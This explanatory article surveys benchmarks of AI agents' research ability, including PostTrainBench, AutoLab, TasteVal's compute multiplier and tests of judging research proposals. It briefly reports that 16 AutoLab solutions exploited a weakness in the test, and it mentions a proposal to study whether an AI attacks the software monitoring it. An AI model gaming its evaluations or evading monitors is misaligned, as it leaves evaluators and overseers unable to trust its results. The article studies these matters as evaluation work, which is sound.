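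Noise badly misled an agent in a related task that involved choosing up to 5,000 of 50,000 training examples to improve a small model's ability to follow instructions. According to notes that Li and colleagues had the agent write afterwards, the model scored a promising 52% on a test of 50 prompts, and the agent spent six rounds of training trying to repeat that result. A test on all 541 prompts then showed that every selection had left the model worse than its original 47.3%. The agent finally trained on eight examples, which barely changed the model, and scored 0.93. The task's scale runs from 38% to 48%, so the original model already gets nearly full marks. A weak starting point makes improvement easy to measure, but the designers set this one below the model's original performance.

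### Current designs compared

Other benchmarks change parts of this design. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) takes 20 problems from 17 machine-learning papers and gives the agent no starting code. *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) provides starting code, but in six of its seven tasks the agent must train a model from scratch, for example to classify small photographs or forecast the temperature of electricity transformers. PostTrainBench, like *AIRS-Bench*, provides no starting code, and its 28 tasks pair each of four base models with each of seven tests.

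| Benchmark | Tasks | Hardware and time per run | Scoring | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 7 | 1–6 H100s, 8 hours | Improvement on a starting solution | Agents ahead at 2 hours, experts at 8 and 32 (2024) |
| AIRS-Bench | 20 | One H200, 24 hours | 0 = weakest valid solution, 1 = best published human result | Agents beat the human result on 4 tasks |
| 1GC-7RC | 7 | One A100, 40–120 minutes | Average relative improvement on the baseline | Proprietary models ahead of open ones |
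| AutoLab | 36 | CPU or one GPU, 2–12 hours | 0 = baseline; the reference scores 0.5 or 1 | Claude Opus 4.7 averages 0.74 |
| PostTrainBench | 28 | One H100, 10 hours | Weighted average over seven tests | Best agent 39.0%, developers' own versions 51.1% |

AIRS-Bench combines measurements in different units, such as correlations and error rates, by converting each one to a common scale on which the weakest valid solution scores 0 and the best published human result scores 1. Suppose a task measures correlation, the weakest solution reaches 0.40 and the human result is 0.90. On a linear scale, an agent that reaches 0.80 gets a normalised score of 0.8, because it has covered 0.40 of the 0.50 between them. (The benchmark's own transforms can make the scale nonlinear between those two points.) The score also depends on how bad the weakest solution is. If that solution had reached only 0.20, the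 same agent would score 0.86 without having done any better. Lupidi and colleagues tested older models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, so current agents would probably beat the human result on more than four tasks.

The 1GC-7RC score divides each improvement by the starting code's result, so a task with a poor baseline can dominate the average. The baseline accuracy for classifying photographs is 34.3%, so a perfect model would improve on it by 192%. For predicting forest types from tables of data, the baseline is 80.6% and the largest possible improvement is 24%. An agent with one very good image model could therefore outrank an agent that did better on most of the other tasks.

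AutoLab covers more than AI research. Only seven of its 36 tasks involve developing a model, while 15 are about speeding up ordinary software, ten are puzzles and four are about GPU programs. Tasks about speed use a logarithmic scale on which the reference solution scores 0.5. In one, the starting program takes 750 milliseconds and the reference takes 100, a 7.5-fold speed-up, so a full score requires the square of that, about 56-fold. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 42-fold speed-up after 44 rounds of changes in about 40 minutes, for a score of roughly 0.93. In most of the model-development tasks, matching the reference already earns the full score of 1, so a better solution can't score higher.

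Li and colleagues ran each of seven models three times on each task, for 756 runs in total. The strongest model's average score was 0.24 higher than the weakest model's, but the gap halved to 0.12 when only the best of the three runs counted. The weaker models could often find a good solution, but not reliably. Reporting only the best run would hide this difference in reliability.

Scores on PostTrainBench have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Rank and colleagues reported 23.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 36.2%. The highest score, 39.0%, came from the paper's own scaffold, in which GLM-5.2 picks from training methods described in over 300 papers and changes one part of the training process at a time. GLM-5.2 scored 31.7% in an ordinary scaffold, so the TrainExplorer scaffold added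 about seven points.

The base models score 7.5% before any training, but this baseline overstates the agents' gains, because part of each gain comes from teaching the model to answer in the expected format. When Rank and colleagues added worked examples to the prompt, the same untrained models scored 18.1%. The developers' own versions score 51.1%, but the comparison is uneven because developers train for many uses while the agent trains for a single test. One agent brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's version, but Google would not want to release the agent's model as a general assistant.

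### What small, scored tasks reward

A short time limit makes time management a large part of the task. Rank and colleagues describe a PostTrainBench run in which Claude Opus 4.5 began by training on 203,178 examples. The command timed out after nearly six hours, with 38% of the training done. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the dataset to 20,000 examples and got a model that solved 28.7% of a set of programming problems. A last round with 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3%. The agent recovered well, but a human researcher could have asked for more time.

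In AutoLab, DeepSeek V4 Pro often used up its time without submitting anything, and GPT-5.4 often stopped after very little exploration. Changing the scaffold can alter this behaviour. On 25 of the tasks, Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.21 in one scaffold and 0.64 in another with instructions to keep optimising. Li and colleagues found much smaller effects with newer models, and the three models they tested in several scaffolds always ranked in the same order.

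A clear score also rewards known methods, provided they work. Li and colleagues took the best of each model's three solutions to each task, 252 in all, and had a language model classify them. They then reviewed by hand every solution it had labelled novel. Only three proved to be new approaches. The largest group, 111 solutions, combined several established techniques, and 16 exploited a weakness in the test. This is a fair result for engineering tasks, where a known method is often the right one, but it means that a high score is little evidence of an ability to invent. (ResearchGym and MLS-Bench ask for new methods more directly.)

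### Whether small-scale winners still win at large scale

AI companies test many ideas on small models before they spend money on a large one. A scaling law helps them do this. It is a formula that predicts a model's loss, its average error at predicting text, from its size and the amount of training data:

$$L(p,d) = \epsilon + \frac{\zeta}{p^{\iota}} + \frac{\eta}{d^{\kappa}}$$

Here $p$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and $d$ is the amount of data. The irreducible error $\epsilon$ would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. Researchers estimate $\epsilon$ and the other four constants from experiments.

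Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted this formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked it on models of up to 268 million. The result depended mostly on how thoroughly they tuned the hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate. With four combinations of settings per model size, no law was visible, and 16 were still too few. With 64, the law appeared but predicted poorly, and it was accurate only with 256.

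Small models need this much tuning because good settings are rare. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. An agent that tries four random combinations on the smallest model has a 28% chance of finding a good one. If it compares two equally sensitive methods this way, there is a 40% chance that it tunes one well and the other badly, so the apparent winner may just have had luckier settings. A benchmark's time limit makes the problem worse, since running 256 training runs one after another would take more than five days even if each took only half an hour.

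Researchers have drawn a wrong conclusion from small models before. Lourie and colleagues recount that an influential 2020 study concluded that developers should increase model size much faster than training data. As a result, the large models of the next few years were trained on too little data. A 2022 study found that size and data should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the disagreement to methodological details that distort results most for small models.

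Even with well-tuned experiments, Lourie and colleagues' formula predicted well across only about one order of magnitude in model size. Beyond that, separate samples of experiments gave very different values for $\epsilon$. They then compared two versions of the transformer, the standard design for language models, which differ in where they normalise the values passing through the network. Normalising before each block worked better at every size tested. For much larger models, the prediction depended on whether the two designs were assumed to have the same irreducible error. If their errors could differ, normalising after each block was predicted to win eventually. If they shared one, normalising before each block was predicted to stay ahead. Lourie and colleagues preferred the second prediction, which agrees with current practice, partly because models that normalise after each block were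 harder to tune.

The method works only for research that changes the model but not the data. Models trained on the same data tend to have the same abilities when they have the same loss, but this doesn't hold when the data differs. This matters because choosing and building data is a large part of what agents do in PostTrainBench. Small models may also be too weak to show any difference between methods. *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that on some benchmarks, models do better than chance only after training with a lot of compute. On the competition problems in PostTrainBench, no agent's models averaged above 5% in March 2026, so a good training method could have scored about the same as a bad one.

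This evidence is about methods, but a benchmark measures agents. An agent that tunes both methods fairly and recognises when a result may not extrapolate has a skill that is useful at any scale, even if its winning method later fails. The usual verifier does not reward that caution, because it scores only the result on the small model. A benchmark could reward it by using the agent's final method to train a larger model that the agent never sees. If data grows in proportion to model size, a model four times as large takes 16 times as much compute to train, which is practical for one final check but not for every experiment.

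### Research that does not shrink

Tasks that fit on one or a few GPUs cannot test whether an agent can handle problems that are common in large training runs but rarely occur in small ones. Suppose that a GPU fails on average once in 50,000 hours. A ten-hour run on one GPU then has a 0.02% chance of a failure, while a run on 10,000 GPUs has a failure about every five hours. Keeping the larger run going requires finding the broken machine, deciding how much work to repeat and noticing when a faulty processor has corrupted results without stopping. Training can also become unstable in a large model even if a smaller version of the same design trained smoothly.

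A benchmark can still test whether an agent can diagnose such faults if someone has kept the records. OpenAI's test of real bugs works roughly this way. Records are less useful for testing what an agent does next, because they contain only the consequences of what the engineers did. If the agent would have restarted the run from an earlier point and the engineers didn't, the records don't show what would have happened.

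Research on abilities that only large models have is also hard to shrink, as is the decision to commit months of computing to one design. That decision is difficult because a mistake is expensive, whereas an agent that wastes a ten-hour run loses about $25 of GPU time and can try again.

### Reasons to keep tasks small

A strong argument for small tasks is that evaluators can run them repeatedly. The time limits of the seven 1GC-7RC tasks add up to seven hours on one GPU, so five runs of each take only 35 GPU-hours per agent. One pass through PostTrainBench takes 280 GPU-hours, and one through AIRS-Bench takes 480. Xu and colleagues found that, for the four least consistent of their 11 main models, the best and worst of three runs on the same task differed by about 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A single run of a much larger task could give a similarly misleading score, and few evaluators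 could afford the repeat runs needed to check.

Small tasks also let people outside AI companies build and check benchmarks. 1GC-7RC comes from a university group and uses a single graphics card. Other groups can rerun its tasks, inspect the code and dispute the scoring. They don't need expert graders because a fixed program computes the score. Groups can still agree on a score that doesn't measure anything important, as the data-selection task shows, but other researchers could find that flaw from the published baseline and the model's original accuracy.

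A small experiment can be more rigorous than a large one. According to Lourie and colleagues, one training run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million. By spending that compute on small runs, a researcher can tune two competing methods properly, repeat the comparison and check it at a second size. A benchmark that gives an agent many small runs can therefore test whether the agent compares methods fairly, which a single large run could not.

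## Separating the choice of experiments from the coding

To compare two methods fairly, an agent has to plan a good comparison and then write code that carries it out correctly. On the small tasks described so far, one agent does both jobs, so a low score could be the fault of either its ideas or its code. Jaffe and Sherburn designed TasteVal to separate the two. They define research taste as the ability to choose interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. TasteVal gives every participant the same problems and measures only the design and interpretation of experiments, which they call experimental taste.

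### How a run works

The tested model plays the Researcher, which decides what experiments to run and draws conclusions from them. It can read the task's files, search the web and keep notes, but it cannot run experiment code. A second agent, the Coder, turns the Researcher's description of each experiment into code, runs it and reports the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, whichever model is being tested.

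Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight real tasks secret but published an example left out of the benchmark. In it, the Researcher chooses training text for a small language model with 33.5 million parameters. The pool holds about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages, and the model trains on 500 million of those tokens. The score is the model's average loss on new text, with each language weighted equally. This is difficult because the pool has about 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu.

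The Researcher first asks for a simple baseline run that gives each language an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens, with no filtering. The Zulu text has to repeat four or five times to fill its share. The Coder builds the dataset, trains the model and returns the loss for each language. The Researcher might then test whether Zulu does as well with less repetition, which would free tokens for another language. A Researcher with poor research taste could instead use the rest of its budget adjusting the learning rate.

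The separation would fail if the Coder improved the Researcher's ideas, so the Coder's instructions forbid it to fill in important gaps, run extra experiments or suggest explanations. Two monitors, both language models, check the exchange. One rejects experiment descriptions that are too vague or that specify code, and its decisions matched Jaffe and Sherburn's labels on all 30 descriptions in a trial. The other sends back any report that contains research advice or scores on the test data. The Researcher sees its scores only on a validation set, a separate sample of the same kind of data, while the hidden test score decides the result.

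A run ends after 40 GPU-hours on one H100 or 120 hours of clock time, whichever comes first. The Researcher can think between experiments without using GPU-hours. Only 1.3% of model runs reached the time limit. The Researcher runs one experiment at a time and must keep working until the budget is gone.

### The human experts

The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and each had research experience related to their task. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before they started. The experts took the Researcher's role with the same Coder and the same budgets as the models, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. A model's result is an average over all its runs, so a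 model that equals the baseline has an average result as good as the best attempt from a small group of specialists.

The experts had to learn an unfamiliar way of working. In the best expert runs, the monitor rejected an average of 5.6 experiments, compared with 0.5 for Claude Opus 5.5. Missing details caused three-quarters of the rejections of human proposals. The experts improved with practice, and their rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten GPU-hours than in the first ten. Rejected proposals use no GPU time, so Jaffe and Sherburn don't treat them as clear evidence that the set-up held the experts back. The ban on AI help limits the comparison more, because a researcher who discusses each result with a model might do better than either would alone.

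### Measuring taste in GPU-hours

Written as a formula, the compute multiplier for a single run is

$$m = \frac{h_{\text{expert}}}{h_{\text{model}}}$$

where $h_{\text{expert}}$ and $h_{\text{model}}$ are the GPU-hours that the expert and the model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 GPU-hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2x. The model's better choice of experiments has saved as much time as a processor twice as fast would have.

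Two runs rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the weaker run's final score. The weaker run counts as taking its full 40 hours, and the stronger run counts as taking only as long as it needed to reach that score. In the example, the expert's run was weaker. If the expert had instead passed the model's final score after 10 hours, the multiplier would be 10/40, or 0.25x. Jaffe and Sherburn combine runs and tasks with a geometric mean, so 4x on one task and 0.25x on another average to 1x. An ordinary mean would give about 2.1x and make the model look better than the expert.

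The multiplier applies to experiments that run one after another. A model with a 2x multiplier needs half the time on the same hardware, but it might not finish in the same time on half the hardware. A longer run gives a Researcher more chances to learn from one result before choosing the next experiment, while extra GPUs only let it run more experiments at once.

A second measure, the performance multiplier, ignores compute and looks only at the final result:

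$$p = \frac{y_{\text{model}} - y_{\text{naive}}}{y_{\text{expert}} - y_{\text{naive}}}$$

Here $y_{\text{model}}$ and $y_{\text{expert}}$ are the final test scores of the model and the expert baseline, and $y_{\text{naive}}$ is the score of a deliberately weak solution. PostTrainBench Lite caps a similar scale at 1, whereas the performance multiplier has no upper limit. In Jaffe and Sherburn's example, the model with the 2x compute multiplier finishes at 1.5, so its performance multiplier is 1.5x.

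### Measuring models far from the expert level

Comparing a model with the experts works only if their scores overlap. Suppose the expert's first submission comes after two GPU-hours. A model that finishes below that submission gets a multiplier of 2/40, or 0.05x, whether it falls just short or far short, because the expert has no earlier result to compare it with. Similarly, a model that takes 20 hours to pass the expert's best score gets 2x, whether it then stops improving or goes on to find a much better solution.

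To measure a wider range, Jaffe and Sherburn use GPT-4 and Claude Opus 5.0 as references alongside the experts. They compare each model with the reference closest to it in release date, treating the experts as if released with Opus 4.8. They then convert the result into human units, using models at levels that can be measured against two neighbouring references.

For example, suppose one such model has a multiplier of 0.5x against the experts and 0.25x against Opus 5.0. Opus 5.0 must then be about twice as efficient as the experts (0.5/0.25). If a newer model has a multiplier of 1.2x against Opus 5.0, its multiplier against the experts is 1.2 × 2, or 2.4x.

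The conversion assumes that the ratio between two references is the same at every score level. The ratio varied up to ninefold between tasks, so Jaffe and Sherburn estimate it separately for each. The results for the newest models depend on this chain of comparisons, but the trend over time seems to depend on it much less. When the researchers compared every model directly with the experts, or changed which models served as links, the doubling time since late 2025 stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months.

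### Results for twenty models

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03x (0.01–0.08) | 0.22x |
| o1 | 0.07x (0.03–0.14) | 0.22x |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28x (0.16–0.54) | 0.70x |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84x (0.45–1.78) | 1.01x |
| Best expert attempts | 1.00x | 1.00x |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60x (0.77–3.02) | 1.13x |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72x (0.75–3.70) | 1.09x |
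| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30x (1.15–4.37) | 1.14x |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole interval is above the expert level. Its advantage could be anywhere from 15% to fourfold. Leaving out the task it refused gives almost the same multiplier, 2.25x. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra probably also beat the experts, although their intervals include 1x.

A single trend line fitted the compute multipliers poorly, so Jaffe and Sherburn looked for a date when the trend changed. They tried splitting the leading models into an earlier and a later group at each release date, and chose the split where two separate lines improved the fit most. This split fell on 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Before then, the compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months, or grew 1.8-fold per year. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), or grown 16-fold per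 year.

The faster trend covers less than a year, and its exact start is uncertain. When Jaffe and Sherburn repeatedly resampled the tasks and runs, the trend changed at the release of GPT-5.2 in 48% of the samples and mostly at nearby releases in the others. The acceleration itself is better supported. Even without the two newest models, 82% of the samples showed a significant change. The interval for the earlier doubling time is wide, from 6.6 to 54 months, but it doesn't overlap with the interval for the later one.

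Final scores show no such acceleration. The performance multiplier doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with an interval from 8.4 to 29.8 months. The best place to split its trend was also December 2025, but if the trend were steady, a change of that size would appear by chance about 12% of the time. Final scores may therefore also have accelerated modestly.

### How one measure can accelerate without the other

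Both trends can hold because progress usually slows during a run. Suppose the expert scores 0.8 after 10 GPU-hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40. A model that finishes at 0.8 has a compute multiplier of 10/40, or 0.25x. If the next model finishes at 1.0, its multiplier is 1x. The final score has risen by a quarter and the compute multiplier has quadrupled.

The real results follow this pattern. From o1 to GPT-5.2, the performance multiplier rose 3.2-fold and the compute multiplier rose fourfold. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose only 1.6-fold, but the compute multiplier rose 8.2-fold. The experts matched o1's final score with about 7% of their budget, or less than three GPU-hours. They were still improving quickly then, so they would have needed little extra time to match a better model. GPT-5.2 and its successors reached scores where the experts needed many hours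 for each further improvement.

Steady growth in final scores could therefore produce accelerating growth in the compute multiplier, even if the models' abilities did not start to improve faster in late 2025. It fits this explanation that the recent doubling time became longer when Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the results as if every run had ended earlier. The three-month figure thus partly reflects the use of 40-hour runs on these eight tasks. It is still more relevant than the 14.6-month figure for a company that wants to know how much experimental compute a model's judgment would save, but the 14.6-month figure is a better guide to how much the finished solutions have improved.

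The same recalculation suggests that shorter runs would make the test cheaper. Ending every run after 10 GPU-hours would have ranked the models in nearly the same order as the full 40, with a correlation of at least 0.97 between the two rankings. Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0x and 2.4x. Runs actually limited to 10 GPU-hours might go differently, because a Researcher told it had less time would plan different experiments.

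### How models and experts used their budgets

In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts began by measuring how much a score varied when they repeated the same experiment. They then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation unless it appeared in more than one run. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a result. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time and stopped more experiments midway. Fable 5.1 still had a higher compute multiplier than the experts, so its advantages elsewhere outweighed this weakness. On noisier problems, failing to check results could hurt its performance much more.

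Jaffe and Sherburn also examined whether the models had new ideas. They took 540 final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, and had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and put each one into one of four classes:

- Tuned submissions follow a known recipe and adjust its settings.
- Composed submissions combine known components in a way that has not appeared before.
- Modified submissions change the structure of at least one borrowed component.
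- Invented submissions contain at least one component that does not exist in the literature.

None of the 540 was invented, and the researchers found no inventions when they labelled about 1,600 more experiments from the most successful tenth of runs, including ideas that had failed. Better runs used more ambitious combinations. Most submissions from runs below 0.5x were tuned, while most from runs above that were composed. Modified submissions were rare until GPT-5.6 Sol.

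The experts invented nothing either, as 20% of their submissions were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. Opus 5.5 therefore beat them at selecting and combining known methods. The lack of inventions is weak evidence that models cannot invent, because it would equally suggest that experienced researchers cannot. A more likely explanation is that 40 GPU-hours and a clear score favour known methods, as on AutoLab.

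### Whether separate roles distort the result

Giving the coding to another agent could hide some of a Researcher's ability. The Researcher sees reports and training curves but never the code, so it might miss a problem it would have noticed while programming. To check this, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 attempt all eight tasks alone, with the same limits on GPU time and clock time. Its compute multiplier was 0.80x, compared with 0.84x when it worked as the Researcher with a separate Coder.

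The two results are statistically indistinguishable, but the test was imprecise. The ratio between them was 1.05, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.67, so separate roles could lower the multiplier by about a third or raise it by two-thirds. The agent working alone did about three times as many training runs but scored its work about half as often. It was also slightly more likely to act on random variation in the validation score.

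The check covers only the case where the Researcher and the Coder are the same model. GPT-4 would probably do much worse alone, because it would have to write all the code itself. A model that programs better than Opus 4.8 might do better alone than with an older Coder. TasteVal removes these differences on purpose, so its scores are better suited to comparing models' judgment than to predicting how much research a model could complete by itself.

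### What the expert comparison supports

On well-defined problems with quick feedback, the best models choose experiments at least as well as strong specialists. Whether this holds for research at AI companies depends partly on how much the feedback helped. In TasteVal, the validation score predicts the test score well, whereas researchers at AI companies often have to build their own measure of progress first. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, two models' multipliers fell by about half. Unlike researchers at AI companies, a Researcher in TasteVal also has no colleagues to coordinate with.

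*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a biology benchmark, measures judgment without this kind of feedback. It gave five agents the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects up to a point where the laboratory had to decide what to do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, though one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The criteria are based on what the laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for choosing a different experiment that would have worked. TasteVal avoids this problem by running the experiment and scoring the outcome. However, Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per TasteVal run and could recover from a bad one, while an agent in LabBench has to commit to a single decision.

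TasteVal also omits the choice of problem, which may be harder for current models than designing experiments. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist in political economy. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. AI research may differ, but the result shows that a model can be much better at one part of research taste than another, so a score for experimental design alone could overstate its taste as a whole.

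Other features of TasteVal probably make the models look worse than they are. Jaffe and Sherburn did little to optimise the scaffold, and the best model's runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. Spending more might improve the results, since Opus 5.0's compute multiplier rose from 0.58x at its lowest reasoning setting to 1.29x at its highest. They also tried a scaffold that made Opus 5.0 keep working while an experiment ran, until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. With this scaffold, the model searched the literature more widely, predicted results in advance and listed conditions for stopping an experiment early. On six tasks, its compute efficiency was 1.38 times as high and its runs cost 53% more, but the interval for the efficiency gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement.

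These uncertainties matter because forecasts of AI progress are sensitive to how fast research taste improves. Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate of taste's recent growth rate into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI might speed up its own development. With that rate, better taste alone made each doubling of research speed come faster than the last in 88% of simulations, up from 51%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the recent trend continues and that taste improves as fast in large-scale research as it does on one H100. It also assumes that models get better at choosing problems as quickly as at designing experiments, which TasteVal cannot test because Jaffe and Sherburn chose all the problems.

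## Testing whether AI can judge research ideas

TasteVal must run experiments to check whether a Researcher chose well, and each run can take 40 GPU-hours. An evaluator can test judgment without GPUs by showing a model two research proposals, asking which is better and comparing the reply with a stored answer. A model can answer hundreds of these questions for less than the cost of one TasteVal run.

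This test costs little because it doesn't run the experiment, so it can't show whether the idea works. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, notes that an idea's value is only weakly observable when someone proposes it, because it depends on experiments that nobody has run yet. The evaluator has to get the right answer from another source, such as experts' preferences, peer reviewers' verdicts, later citations or the results of past experiments.

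### What happened when people carried out the ideas

Two studies from Stanford University show how much the judgment of a research idea on paper can differ from the result of carrying it out. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, recruited over 100 researchers in natural language processing to write ideas and to review human and AI ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel. The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) notes that each person contributed one idea, while the AI system generated many and selected from them.

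Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 other researchers each carry out one of these ideas, assigned at random. People had written 19 of the 43 ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote a short paper about it. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from scored the papers from 1 to 10.

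| Measure | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. They ended lower on all four, but with only 43 ideas these differences are not statistically significant. The study is therefore good evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead, but weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

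Reviewers of the original proposals had often assumed that the method would work. Once they could see results, they noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and methods that barely improved on simple ones. For six AI ideas, the researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out those six did not change the conclusions. For most measures, an idea's score before execution correlated only weakly with its score afterward, which is a problem for any benchmark that treats ratings of unexecuted ideas as the right answers.

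All the ideas were about ways to prompt language models, and the AI ideas came from a 2024 model. Repeating the study with current models would be expensive. At the study's pay rates, the 43 projects and 181 reviews cost about $123,000, excluding computing costs.

Newer work tests parts of the result without repeating the design. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compares AI-generated economics papers with human ones and finds the AI papers 2.23 standard deviations behind in idea quality and 0.90 behind in execution. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* describes a system that runs AI ideas automatically and uses the results to develop new ones. Within ten rounds, the system found training methods that substantially beat standard baselines, so AI ideas can succeed when they are selected by experiment. *IdeaTaste* (2026) uses newer models and has reviewers rate the feasibility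 and expected success of the models' proposals, but those ratings are again predictions made without running the experiments.

### Expert preference

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. One proposal was to test whether seeing records of its own earlier sessions helps an AI system attack the software that monitors it.

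Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence, with four researchers on each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. At the planned pace of two and a half hours per person for every five questions, the exercise took about 90 hours of expert time, which is less time than one researcher spent on one idea in the execution study.

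Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched only 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Overall agreement was no higher afterwards, at 49%, but it rose from 59% to 68% among judgments that a researcher had marked as strongly confident. Baig and colleagues found from transcripts that one researcher had misread the proposal in 17% of disagreements, which a conversation can fix. In another 23%, the two researchers had different expectations about facts that only an experiment could settle, such as how well a technique would generalise.

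For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which one strongly confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They also let each proposal appear in at most ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers agree with the stored answers 77% of the time. Few researchers had scored both proposals in a pair, so the estimate mostly combines scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

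Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, with 60%. The standard error of a score $p$ on $n$ independent pairs is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{92}} \approx 0.051$$

The 95% interval, about two standard errors either way, runs from roughly 50% to 70%, so Fable 5 could be barely better than chance or nearly as good as the experts. The true uncertainty is larger because the 92 pairs reuse only 50 proposals and so are not independent. Halving the width of the interval would take about 368 pairs, four times as many.

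Choosing the best of many models also makes a high score by chance more likely. A model that guesses has about a 4% chance of getting at least 55 of the 92 pairs right, which is 60%. If 19 models guessed independently, there would be about an even chance that at least one of them did that well. The stronger evidence that Fable 5 has real skill is that its accuracy rose with extra reasoning, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest. Extra reasoning helped by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

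The gap between Fable 5 and the experts is more certain, at about two and a half standard errors. Part of it arises because the models often judged proposals by how well they answered their research question, which the instructions had told both researchers and models to ignore. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals addressed the same question. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% when predicting the researchers' preferences and 62% when giving its own, so the wording of the instructions can also change the ranking of models.

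Even a perfect score would show only that a model matched the answers of ten researchers. One of them supplied about 40% of the stored answers, and all ten came from two organisations. The model could replace some of their feedback on proposals, but it would also share their mistakes about which techniques work.

### Reviewers' verdicts

Peer review provides far more judgments than an evaluator could afford to commission. To build *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, between 2022 and 2026. They kept papers whose reviewers agreed closely about soundness, meaning whether the methods can support the conclusions. A language model then extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan, leaving out the results. The benchmark has 1,099 of these reconstructed proposals, of which reviewers considered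 641 sound and 458 unsound.

Twelve models classified each proposal. On average, they approved 91.8% of the sound proposals and 74.0% of the unsound ones. When Ho and colleagues told the models to reject anything that was not clearly strong, approval fell to 36.2% of the sound proposals and 19.9% of the unsound ones, and GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal.

The stricter instruction made the models reject more proposals but did not make them better judges. The average of their accuracy on sound proposals and their accuracy on unsound ones was about 59% with the standard instruction and 58% with the strict one. Suppose an agent has 100 ideas, half of them unsound. With the standard instruction, it would approve about 83, of which 37 are unsound. It would avoid 17 experiments, but the share of unsound ideas among those it approved would be 45%, down only slightly from 50%. With the strict instruction,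 it would approve 28 ideas, 10 of them unsound, and reject 32 of the 50 sound ones.

The main weakness is that the conference reviewers had read the complete papers. They may have marked down a good plan that was carried out badly, which a model could not know from the plan. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without seeing any results. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound, so the reviewers' access to results does not explain why the models approve so many unsound proposals. However, only one researcher judged each proposal, and the benchmark has no human score to compare with the models' scores.

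The models can recognise obvious mistakes. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer tested the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. This suggests that such models could screen for severe flaws, while people or small experiments deal with the less obvious cases.

### Later citations

Citations are free, and there are millions of them. In TastyBench, a test from 2025, models read descriptions of two papers' approaches, without the results, and predicted which paper gained citations faster. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were all poor at this. The test covered only 38 papers from early 2024, all on the narrow topic of using reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning, so it could not show whether the models were worse than people.

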